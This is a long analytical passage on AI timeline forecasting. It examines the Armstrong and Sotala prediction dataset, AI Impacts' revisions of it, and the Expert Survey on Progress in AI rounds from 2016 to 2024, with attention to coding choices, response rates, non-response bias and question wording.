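The midpoint rule works well for narrow ranges. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. That is a range of about 13 to 30 years, with its midpoint in 1980, only a year after Good's central guess. But in 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that it would take "five to 500 years". The midpoint of that range is in the year 2229. Someone who thinks in multiples, as Good did, would put the middle at 50 years, which is 2027. (McCarthy's remark isn't in the later, revised version of the collection. Both quotations come from Muehlhauser, in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*)

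Phrases such as "within thirty years" and "during this century" were even harder to interpret, because they could describe a range or just its end. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and decided case by case. For a 2010 prediction of "during this century", the midpoint would be 2055 and the end would be 2100, so his choice could move the entry by 45 years.

In the first write-up, Armstrong called some of his choices "somewhat arbitrary". He published the data with and without his own dates and invited readers to code the statements themselves. He asked them to settle on their rules beforehand and to report their results whether or not they matched his. One entry was his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he classed as a non-expert's and said he no longer stood by.

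### AI Impacts' revision

AI Impacts took up the invitation and also cleaned the data. As AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains, it removed several kinds of entry:

- summary results from large surveys, each of which had counted as one prediction
- apparent duplicates that came from different sources
- repeat predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart
- data that someone seemed to have collected in a biased way, where AI Impacts couldn't correct the bias
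- statements that didn't seem to be about general AI.

It also added a few predictions that the original search had missed. Overall, the list that Armstrong and Sotala analyzed shrank from 95 predictions to 65. The deleted entries are still on the last sheet of the spreadsheet, most of them with an explanation.

Removing repeats is sensible because a futurist who gives the same date in three books has only one opinion. The ten-year limit is a compromise that still counts a person twice if they made predictions in 1990 and 2005, on the reasonable assumption that 15 years is long enough to reconsider.

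AI Impacts then replaced Armstrong's single date with two. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year by which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not to exist. The maximum improbable year (maxIY) is the latest year at which a statement implies that it is less likely than not to exist. A statement can have one or both of these dates.

Three invented statements, all from 2010, show how the methods differ:

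| Statement made in 2010 | Armstrong's date | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will arrive in about 30 years" | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |
| "AI will arrive within 30 years" | 2025 as a range, 2040 as an end date | 2040 | none |
| "AI will not arrive before 2080" | 2080 | none | 2080 |

Both methods treat the first statement the same way, since "about 2040" suggests that AI is unlikely before then and likely after. The second says only that AI will probably exist by 2040. The speaker might think that it will probably exist by 2020 too, so the statement doesn't imply that AI is unlikely in any year. The third implies that AI is unlikely until 2080, but not when, if ever, it becomes likely. Armstrong's rules don't mention this kind of statement, but he only ever used a date the speaker gave or the midpoint of a range, so he could only have used 2080. That would treat the statement as a forecast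 of when AI will arrive, which it isn't.

Neither method is always better. People who say "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" probably differ by less than the 50 years that Armstrong's midpoint rule can put between them. But someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, even though they almost certainly expect it much sooner. A person's minPY can be later than the year in which they think AI becomes more likely than not, but it can't be earlier, so the median minPY is probably somewhat later than what these people believed.

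The real statements gave these results:

| | Armstrong's date, original list | Armstrong's date, revised list | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2030 | 2030 | 2037 | 2033 |
| Mean | 2040 | 2046 | 2067 | 2067 |

Removing so many entries left Armstrong's median at 2030, but interpreting the remaining ones differently moved it by three to seven years. Even seven years is small compared with the disagreement among the predictors. The gap between 2033 and 2037 has no special meaning, because some statements have only one of the two dates, so the medians cover different sets of people.

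The means are much later than the medians because of a few extreme predictions. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) mentions a prediction from 2012 that gave the year 3012. In a list of 65 dates, changing one entry from 2037 to 3012 raises the mean by 15 years, which is half the distance between the median and mean minPY. AI Impacts calls its own means "fairly meaningless".

### Who made the predictions

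Luke Muehlhauser helped commission the original collection for the Singularity Institute. In 2016, while advising a philanthropic funder on AI risk, he examined who had made the predictions in the revised list. He attributes 5 of the 65 predictions to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 to people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He counts 29 others, but this would bring the total to 75, so it is probably a slip for 19. That also fits his statement that the first three groups make up about 70% of the list.

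These 65 predictions are less independent than predictions from 65 strangers would be. The futurists had argued with each other for years. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, and included a leading mathematician and a historian, but they didn't choose to make public statements about AI. They answered similar questions within about a year of each other, so more than a third of the "public statements" are closer to responses to a small survey.

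Muehlhauser thinks the search was probably biased toward people the searchers could easily find. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders had been active on one of the futurists' mailing lists. People with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different predictions. Muehlhauser came across several predictions that were missing from the list, even though he wasn't searching systematically.

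He also found that much of the collection came from secondary sources, which often differed from the originals. For example, the original list has an entry for Brad Darrach, the journalist whose 1970 *Life* feature quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The article is generally unreliable, since it also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Dates taken from this kind of source may reflect the optimism of journalists rather than that of the people they quote.

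### Experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AI. Armstrong and colleagues report that the two groups' dates were similarly spread out, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding predictions beyond 2100. The groups also looked a similar number of years ahead, with 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert ones putting AI 16 to 25 years away.

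This finding came from a spreadsheet error. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) reports that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert, but had eight for how the person had arrived at the prediction, such as by a model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts. The label seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition without giving further reasons, as well as non-experts who relied on what experts said. An AI researcher who used a model to predict a date would have been counted as a non-expert.

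Several people, including the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, were in both groups because one of their predictions was labeled as an expert's and another wasn't. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, was labeled only as a non-expert, while Darrach was labeled as an expert. Grace found only about ten obviously doubtful labels among the 95, so the groups weren't random, but they were muddled enough that comparing them provides little evidence about expertise. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

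Correct labels wouldn't have settled the question either. With groups of 62 and 33, the margin of error on the difference between two percentages like these would be about 20 points even if both groups were random samples, which they were not. The data might have looked like this even if experts were much more or much less likely than non-experts to choose 16 to 25 years. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* also points out that agreement between the two groups might only mean that journalists get their dates from experts.

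Armstrong and Sotala had another reason to doubt experts, which the error doesn't affect. Research on expert judgement finds that people judge best when they do a task repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Chess players get this feedback in every game, but a scientist who predicts human-level AI for 2040 has to wait until then for it, which is too late to improve through practice.

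Their evidence that predictions disagree is also still valid. Gaps of 50 years between two predictions are common in the collection, and at least one prediction in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more. AI Impacts accepts that many individual predictions are therefore poor, but argues that the whole set could still be informative, just as the average of many bad guesses can be quite good.

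Some of the disagreement is about what would count as AI. When Kruel asked about machines roughly as good as humans, the AI researcher Pei Wang took this to mean a system that processes information on roughly the same principles as people do, regardless of what it can do. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, changed the question to when AI could perform around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. Their dates would go into the same column, although either event could happen decades before the other. Wang and Nilsson had room to explain their definitions because they were being interviewed. Most of the other people in the collection probably had their own definitions too, but nobody can recover them now.

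### The cluster at 15 to 25 years

The collection's most famous result is that people tend to predict AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they make the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of the 62 predictions labeled as expert and 13 of the 33 others were for 16 to 25 years ahead. Combining the groups avoids the problem of faulty labels and gives 34 of 95, or 36%.

One explanation is that predicting "20 years" is convenient for researchers, because it lets them say they are working on something important that will arrive fairly soon, but they will probably have retired or moved on before anyone can check. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the rival theory that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

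One reason to be careful about the 36% is that Armstrong chose the range after seeing the data. He set out to test the stereotype that new technologies are always 20 to 30 years away, and he reported in his first write-up that the predictions didn't quite fit it but would fit a range of 15 to 25. Any set of predictions has a most common distance, and a range drawn around it afterward will always seem to contain a lot of them. A fair test would need a new set of predictions.

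The coding could also have created part of the cluster. If Armstrong read "within 30 years", "within 40 years" and "within 50 years" as ranges, their midpoints were 15, 20 and 25 years ahead. These predictions would all fall in the cluster or at its edge, though none of the speakers had mentioned a date so soon. The published accounts don't give the number of entries he treated this way.

Armstrong's recount suggests that the cluster is weaker than it first seemed. After Grace found the error, he repeated the analysis with AI Impacts' groups and its minPY dates, and 36% of the predictions fell between 10 and 25 years ahead. The percentage is the same as before, but the range is 15 years wide instead of ten. If those predictions were spread evenly across the range, any ten-year stretch of it would contain about 24% of all predictions.

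In the recount, the share was highest among AGI researchers, at 54%, and lowest among people outside AI and futurism, at 13%. The percentages fit a total of 58 predictions, only eight of them from outsiders, so the 13% is probably one person. Commenting on the recount, Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but he still saw a clear preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the outsiders.

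The preference, if it is real, may come from honest ignorance rather than a wish to avoid being proved wrong. Muehlhauser suggests that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years. Less than 10 seems too soon when nobody knows how to build it, and more than 50 seems overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle. He proposed checking whether old forecasts of space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers show the same preference, which would be a good test of whether it is specific to AI.

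Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure "weak evidence" when they first present it, although their conclusion is firmer. AI Impacts also sees weak evidence that people tend to predict human-level AI in about 20 years, and little evidence that a bias causes this.

### Failed predictions and early ones

By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how many years away these predictors had expected it to be and found an "uncanny similarity" to the rest of the collection. They inferred that recent predictors were probably making the same mistakes as those whose predictions had already failed.

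AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that this inference is wrong, because short predictions fail sooner than long ones. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. If there is still no AI by the end of 2010, six of the twelve predictions have failed: three of the 10-year ones, two of the 20-year ones and one of the 30-year ones. The 10-year predictions make up half of the failures but a third of all predictions, even though people made the same three predictions every decade.

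If predictors' habits never change, the failed predictions should have shorter distances than the collection as a whole. When the distances are similar in both, it suggests that recent predictors are choosing a different mix. This is almost the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded. But 15 predictions are too few to support either reading with much confidence, since moving one changes the percentages by about seven points.

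A more direct test compares old predictions with new ones, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts split its revised list at the year 2000 and measured how far each person's minPY was from the date of the prediction. The two groups were similar. At any given distance, the share of people who had predicted AI by then differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and its distance was only 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

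However, most of the predictions were made within 20 years of each other, so this is mainly a comparison of the 1990s with the 2000s and gives little evidence about the long run. Muehlhauser found only three predictions in the revised list made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz.

All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, while the median for the whole list was 30 years. If each had an independent, even chance of falling below the median, all six would do so only 1.6% of the time. This is some evidence that early predictors were more optimistic, but the six predictions were not independent, because five of them came from the first generation of AI scientists, who shared many of the same assumptions.

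AI Impacts compares these six with Michie's survey, which had about ten times as many respondents and a median estimate of 50 years. The simplest explanation for the difference is that optimistic researchers were more likely to publish a date. Most early publications on AI gave no indication of how fast their authors expected the field to progress.

AI Impacts notes that a reasonable person could say human-level AI was 30 years away in 1990 and say the same in 2010. It accepts that such repetition is some evidence against the predictions, since two decades of research seem to have made no difference. But someone might think that human-level AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, because it depends on a discovery that could come at any time. That person should give it a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years. If 20 years pass without the discovery and nothing else changes their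 mind, they should still say 30 years.

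## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 2016 to 2024

Between 2016 and 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers the same question about human-level AI four times in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Because the question was the same, readers don't have to interpret what each respondent meant by "AI" or "within 30 years", as Armstrong had to do with public statements. Over that period, the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2042. Critics doubt the survey mainly because most researchers who receive it don't respond.

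### From a list of papers to a set of answers

AI Impacts uses lists of published papers to find people to survey. In 2016 and 2022 it looked for everyone who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added ICLR, another machine learning conference, AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI topics, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. A published paper is the only qualification, so a doctoral student who is the sixth author of one paper gets the same invitation as the head of a laboratory, and their answers count equally in the aggregate. This standard of expertise is looser than Müller and Bostrom's list of the 100 most cited authors, but the organisers cannot pick people whose views they like.

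Next the team looks for email addresses. In 2022 it found them in the papers, other public data and the records of earlier surveys, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). It had split the list of authors at random with another group that was running its own survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 20,066 emails, of which 1,607 bounced. Dividing the 2,778 respondents by the remaining 18,459 addresses gives the published response rate of 15%. Including the bounced addresses would lower it to 14%.

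Researchers get an advance notice, then the deliberately vague invitation with an offer of payment (about $50 in 2023), then reminders. In 2022 the reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8–9% to about 17%. Grace also sent the 2022 invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, to see which drew more replies. None made a consistent difference, but Grace was changing other parts of the message at the same time and says in the AI Impacts methodology FAQ that this was not a careful experiment.

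To find questions that people misread, the team had test respondents explain aloud what each question meant and how they would answer it as they took the survey. This is an easy way to catch problems like the one Müller and Bostrom had with the word "most".

The survey takes about 15 minutes, which is too short for all the questions, so each person gets a random selection. In 2023 the HLMI forecast used answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL forecast used answers from 774, while each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, got about 250 estimates. The smaller numbers come from this random assignment, though some readers have taken them as a sign that respondents skipped questions. Because the selection is random, 250 answers represent the respondents as fairly as answers from all 2,778 would, but less precisely.

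In 2022 the team dropped answers that were logically impossible, such as a lower chance of HLMI by a later year than by an earlier one. Other answers were ambiguous. Someone who gave a 20% chance by the first year, 30% by the second and 50% by the third could have meant these as cumulative probabilities, or might have thought the three had to add up to 100%. The team dropped answers like this when the same person had also given impossible ones elsewhere.

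### The four rounds

The first round's figures come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, and the rest from AI Impacts' own accounts and Portfolio.

| Round | Authors invited | Contacted | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 papers, two venues | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2021 papers, two venues | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 |
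| 2023 | 2022 papers, six venues | 18,459 working addresses | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2023 papers, six venues | 19,874 addresses | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 |

AI Impacts has reported the 2022 result as both 2059 and 2060. In August 2022 it published an aggregate of 36.6 years, rounded it to 37 and added it to 2022 to get 2059. Portfolio still uses that date. The later journal paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2060, although it also describes the 2022 forecast as 37 years away. The extra year probably comes from rounding, since people answered in the summer of 2022 and 37 years from then is the middle of 2059, which can round to either year. Depending on which date is used, the forecast moved 12 or 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

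The forecast for human-level AI barely moved in the six years after 2016, then moved by more than a decade in about 15 months. Grace and colleagues tested whether the second change could be due to chance, using respondents who had been given fixed probabilities. If opinion had stayed the same, a difference that large would have appeared in about one in 10,000 surveys.

The change was much smaller at the early end of the curve, where the year by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. The 2022 forecast already included a small chance of very early arrival, and the probability that researchers added in 2023 was for the 2030s and 2040s.

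The 2023 curve also has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 one, because almost four times as many people responded and the team could estimate the average opinion more precisely. Individual forecasts were still spread very widely around that average, so the narrower margin does not reflect growing agreement among researchers.

Respondents also answered questions that allowed a second estimate of when HLMI would arrive, without having to name a date. They said how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If a respondent had worked in an area for eight years and thought it had covered 30% of the distance, the area would need almost 19 more years at the same speed. In 2023, the median of these projections was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question. Hanson's informal version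 of the question about past progress had suggested two centuries.

Two problems make this agreement less reassuring. Each projection covers one area, while HLMI requires machines to do everything, so the slowest area should set the date and HLMI should come later than the typical projection. The calculation also assumes a steady pace, but 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, against 17% who thought it had been faster in the first. If progress is accelerating, HLMI should come earlier than the calculation implies. The sizes of these two opposing effects are unknown.

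Forecasts for narrower tasks moved less than the HLMI forecast. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average change was one year. This is partly because most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates could not move 13 years earlier as the HLMI date did. Fifteen of the 18 tasks from the 2016 survey had later dates in the newer surveys, even though the date for HLMI was earlier. The team kept every old task on the list, whether or not it thought AI could already do it, and respondents who hadn't heard that AI had done a task would still have predicted it a few years ahead. That would make the dates move later without anybody becoming more pessimistic.

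### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". "Sooner" refers to the HLMI date of 2042, five years earlier than in a survey taken 14 months before. "Unsafe" refers to the chance respondents gave that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents put this chance at 10% or more, and that the median answer to the general version of the question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%.

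AI Impacts discarded 472 of the 2,052 responses to this round, or 23%, because it had invited those people by mistake. If they were as likely to reply as everyone else, then about 4,600 of the 19,874 invitations were also mistakes. That leaves 1,580 responses from about 15,300 intended authors, which is still a response rate of about 10%. Dividing 1,580 by all 19,874 invitations would give 8%, which is too low because the total still includes the mistaken invitations.

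AI Impacts also describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents. The claim may be left over from a description of the 2023 round.

The 2024 results took 21 months to appear, far longer than those of the two previous rounds. AI Impacts put its 2022 results online the day after the survey closed, and *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 results less than eleven weeks after that survey closed. In July 2025, AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, asked other forum users for something newer than the published surveys, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. They were still "coming soon" in October 2025 and came out in September 2026.

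The delay in releasing the 2024 results matters more than it would in a slower field. The largest change in the series, from 2060 to 2047, took place between two surveys about 15 months apart, and the 2024 results took longer than that to become available outside the team. Respondents answered before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so the 2042 estimate is good evidence of what researchers thought in December 2024 but much weaker evidence of what they thought when the news reports appeared.

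The 2024 round probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, as its organisers acknowledge. If the Anthropic staff whom Sacher and colleagues surveyed are typical, researchers at these companies expect faster progress than outsiders do, and including more of them would make the survey's predicted date earlier.

Including more researchers from the leading companies probably wouldn't make the aggregate forecast much earlier. Suppose that these researchers make up 5% of the field, that the survey missed all of them, and that they give HLMI a 90% chance by 2042 while everyone else gives it 50%. Including them in proportion to their numbers would raise the aggregate to 52%. The better reason to worry about their absence is that they may have seen systems and results that other researchers haven't. Even if they all replied, an average that weights every respondent equally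 would hide that knowledge.

Other ways to hear from these people also have selection problems. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report from 2026, describes video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research recorded with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are over-represented and that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say. The 12 interviews it had released included only one person from Anthropic, a former employee.

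### Changed minds or changed samples

AI Impacts invites a new set of authors each time, so the aggregate could move even if no individual changed their mind. Suppose 100 researchers give HLMI, on average, a 50% chance by 2060. If 100 newcomers join the field a few years later and give it 70% on average, the aggregate rises to 60% solely because of the newcomers.

Something like this could have happened between 2016 and 2022. The team contacted 1,634 NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2016. In 2022, it gave part of its list of authors from the same conferences to another group, then contacted about 4,271 people itself. Most of them had probably not been on the 2016 list.

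Surveying the same people twice can separate the two explanations. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did this in 2019, inviting both new researchers and those who had answered the 2016 survey. They published the results in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. In aggregate, the people who answered both surveys gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062 when asked in 2016, and by 2076 when asked in 2019. The time they expected it to take to reach a 50% chance had therefore grown from 46 years to 57.

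The change was not statistically significant. A shift of this size could easily have come from chance in such a small group, so it does not show that AI researchers became more sceptical between 2016 and 2019. It also does not support the idea that individuals were steadily moving their dates earlier during those years while the arrival of newcomers hid the trend. It fits better with the main surveys, where forecasts stayed flat and then suddenly moved earlier after 2022.

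Only the re-contacted group is useful for this comparison. AI Impacts warns that Zhang and colleagues reworded many of their survey questions, including the definition of HLMI, so much of the data isn't directly comparable with the 2016 or 2022 rounds. In 2022 AI Impacts tried a similar design, writing to everyone who had completed either earlier survey and giving them the same questions as before instead of a new random selection. The dates in the table, however, compare the full samples of each round.

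The evidence that people changed their minds is stronger for the drop between 2022 and 2023, even without a panel. The two populations had published only a year apart, so newcomers had little time to replace earlier researchers. The team added four venues, but Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues and the original two had similar opinions. A lot had also happened that could change a researcher's mind, starting with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

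Respondents' answers about what would happen after HLMI hardly changed. In both years the median respondent saw a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If the 2023 survey had simply attracted more people who are excited by advanced AI, these figures would probably have gone up too. Respondents seem instead to have expected HLMI sooner while keeping much the same view of what would follow it.

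That argument doesn't work as well for the five-year drop in 2024. The response rate had fallen by about a third from the previous round, and the median answer on extinction had doubled. Researchers may really have become more worried and come to expect HLMI sooner, and there was enough AI progress in 2024 to explain both. But we would see the same pattern if people who think a lot about advanced AI had kept replying while others got tired of the emails. (The doubling sounds more dramatic than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers.)

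### Who doesn't answer

In 2023, 85% of the people contacted did not take the survey. If their views differ from those of the respondents, the results could be heavily biased. Suppose respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and nonrespondents would have given it 40%. The average for everyone contacted would then be 41.5%, and the chance would not reach 50% until several years later.

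When Grace posted the 2023 results, a reader using the name lilly objected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks of AI, so they might not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently from those who did. Lilly gave the team credit for trying to reduce this problem but remained sceptical of any survey with such a low response rate.

Grace answered this kind of criticism at length in October 2025, in the AI Impacts methodology FAQ. Most of the criticism and most of the replies are about the survey's risk figures, but some of the replies also help to defend the predicted dates.

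Grace's reply about the response rate applies to the whole survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A 15% response rate is respectable by that standard, but the comparison doesn't show whether the 85% who didn't respond differ from those who did. If they do, the results could be biased, even if such bias is common in large surveys.

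The dropout figures apply to the questions about both risk and dates. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page, and at least 90% of the people who saw any given ordinary question answered it. About 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer something, and extinction came up only on the third. People who started the survey and quit because they objected to the questions could therefore have biased the results very little. Lilly's complaint, however, was about people who never opened the survey, and these figures don't cover them.

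For those people, Grace relies partly on the vagueness of the invitation. The email didn't mention AI risk, so someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense couldn't decline for that reason. This works less well for dates, because the email did say that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". A researcher who considers all long-range forecasting a waste of time knew enough to delete it. Dreyfus, who refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's poll, would probably have deleted it.

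A few people stay away because of their opinions. In 2024 the team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they had declined. Only a dozen did so, and two of them mentioned, among other reasons, wanting to prevent harm they expected from this kind of research. People who work on AI safety, by contrast, are keen to take part. They often know about the survey, and a handful wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations.

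Grace's best evidence that this second group doesn't account for the results comes from a question about how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal". Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for all respondents. People who had barely considered the subject are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, so this is strong evidence about the risk estimates. It doesn't settle whether the group affects the predicted dates, since researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI might expect it sooner. Checking that would require the same comparison with the HLMI answers.

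The team also looked up demographic details for many people who hadn't responded. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes from AI, good or bad, which again matters more for the risk answers than for the dates. Only about one in ten of the people contacted were women, so their share of the respondents would have been about 7% instead of 10%, which is too small a difference to change an average much.

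People with undergraduate degrees from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. This is the response gap that does affect dates, because in each of the first three rounds they expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who studied in North America. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016 the Asian group put HLMI 30 years away and the North American group put it 74 years away. But the effect on the aggregate is probably modest. If 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia, they would make up about 34% of respondents. Even if their probability of HLMI by a particular year were 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's, correcting their share would raise the aggregate for that year by only about one point.

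These checks are reassuring, but they cover only what the team could look up about a stranger, such as where the person went to university. The difference that matters most here is whether someone thinks human-level AI is a silly idea, which isn't on their web page.

Grace also defends ESPAI by comparing it with a survey that O'Donovan and colleagues published in 2025. Their survey was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI (about 4,250 respondents compared with 2,778), but its response rate was 4%, which implies more than 100,000 invitations. According to AI Impacts, O'Donovan and colleagues don't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and they chose the population themselves in a way that outsiders can't check. A larger sample gives a more precise average, but that average can still be biased if the respondents aren't representative.

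The comparison comes from Grace, the head of a rival survey, and one part of it looks weaker in hindsight. Grace criticizes O'Donovan and colleagues for apparently excluding 20% of their completed surveys. Eleven months later, AI Impacts published a round that excluded 23% of responses. It is reasonable to exclude people who should never have been invited, but readers need to know the reasons in both cases before criticizing either survey for the percentage it excluded.

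The two surveys can also give different impressions of what worries researchers. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently the same one, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is consistent with ESPAI's median of 5% or 10%, because someone can see a one-in-ten chance of disaster in the long run and still worry more about misinformation this year. But it suggests that the ESPAI figures are a poor guide to how much researchers think about existential risk.

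Grace accepts that some non-response bias remains and suggests measuring it by offering some people much more than $50. For example, the team could offer $500 each to 500 randomly chosen authors. If half of them replied and gave the same dates as everyone else, it would be hard to argue that the usual respondents are unrepresentative. If their dates were ten years later, the published dates would need a correction. The experiment would cost at most $250,000 and would test for bias in both the dates and the answers about risk.

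## How question wording and curve fitting change the date

Even if every researcher replied to ESPAI, the date would depend on how AI Impacts worded the question and combined the answers. The effect of the wording is unusually easy to measure because AI Impacts assigns versions of the question at random. Two large, random groups of researchers should have similar opinions on average, so if one group gives a much later date, the wording is the likely cause.

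### Every task or every occupation

Some ESPAI respondents predict when HLMI will arrive, and others predict when FAOL will. Grace and colleagues define HLMI as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They define FAOL as arriving "when all occupations are fully automatable", and an occupation counts as automatable once machines "can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents also read a second version of the FAOL definition, which requires only that someone could build machines to do the work of each occupation better and at lower cost than people.

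If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation people could still be better at, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The FAOL wording even sounds slightly easier, since it only requires that someone could build the machines. But respondents put FAOL much further away:

| Round | HLMI 50% year | FAOL 50% year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
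| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues and those for 2024 from Portfolio. (Grace and colleagues also give 2136 for the 2016 FAOL date in one place, but 2138 fits the wait of 122 years in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*.)

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is already in the raw answers, so curve fitting did not create it. According to Adamczewski, among researchers asked in 2023 how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL.

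The gap is much smaller at the early end of the curves, where the 2023 aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037. When Adamczewski reran the published method, FAOL rose from 20% in 2051 to 50% in 2110 (the published date is 2116), or about half a percentage point a year. HLMI rose almost two points a year between the same two probabilities. If researchers became five points more confident about both events, the HLMI date would move by less than three years and the FAOL date by about ten.

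This helps to explain why FAOL dates vary so much. Between 2022 and 2023 the FAOL date fell by 48 years and the HLMI date by 13, but this doesn't necessarily mean researchers changed their minds nearly four times as much about occupations as about tasks. The FAOL date is also based on fewer answers (202 in 2022, compared with 461 for HLMI).

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they mention several differences between the questions that might contribute. One is that only the HLMI group had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL group could allow for wars and other disasters. This difference probably explains little of the gap. The median answers were a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and a 10% chance of FAOL within 50 years. If a researcher thought the two events were equally likely without a major disruption and impossible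 with one, they would have to put the chance of disruption at 80% to give both answers. That seems far too pessimistic for a typical AI researcher.

The questions asked just before FAOL are a better candidate. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when it would be. Someone who has just predicted that research mathematicians will not be automatable until 2100 can hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. People in the HLMI group did not have to think of the hardest occupation to automate before answering.

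The most common type of final occupation suggested in 2023 was computer and mathematical work (91 suggestions), followed by the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56). AI researchers often chose jobs like their own. They know the difficulties of that work well, but they may also find it easier to imagine machines replacing other people.

But respondents also gave surprisingly late dates for single occupations. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and the automation of AI research in 109, while those who had studied in North America expected them in 74 and 124 years. AI research consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do AI research. The question named one job, so the late dates can't be explained by respondents trying to think of the last occupation to be automated. Thinking about a job rather than tasks seems to lead people to give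 later dates.

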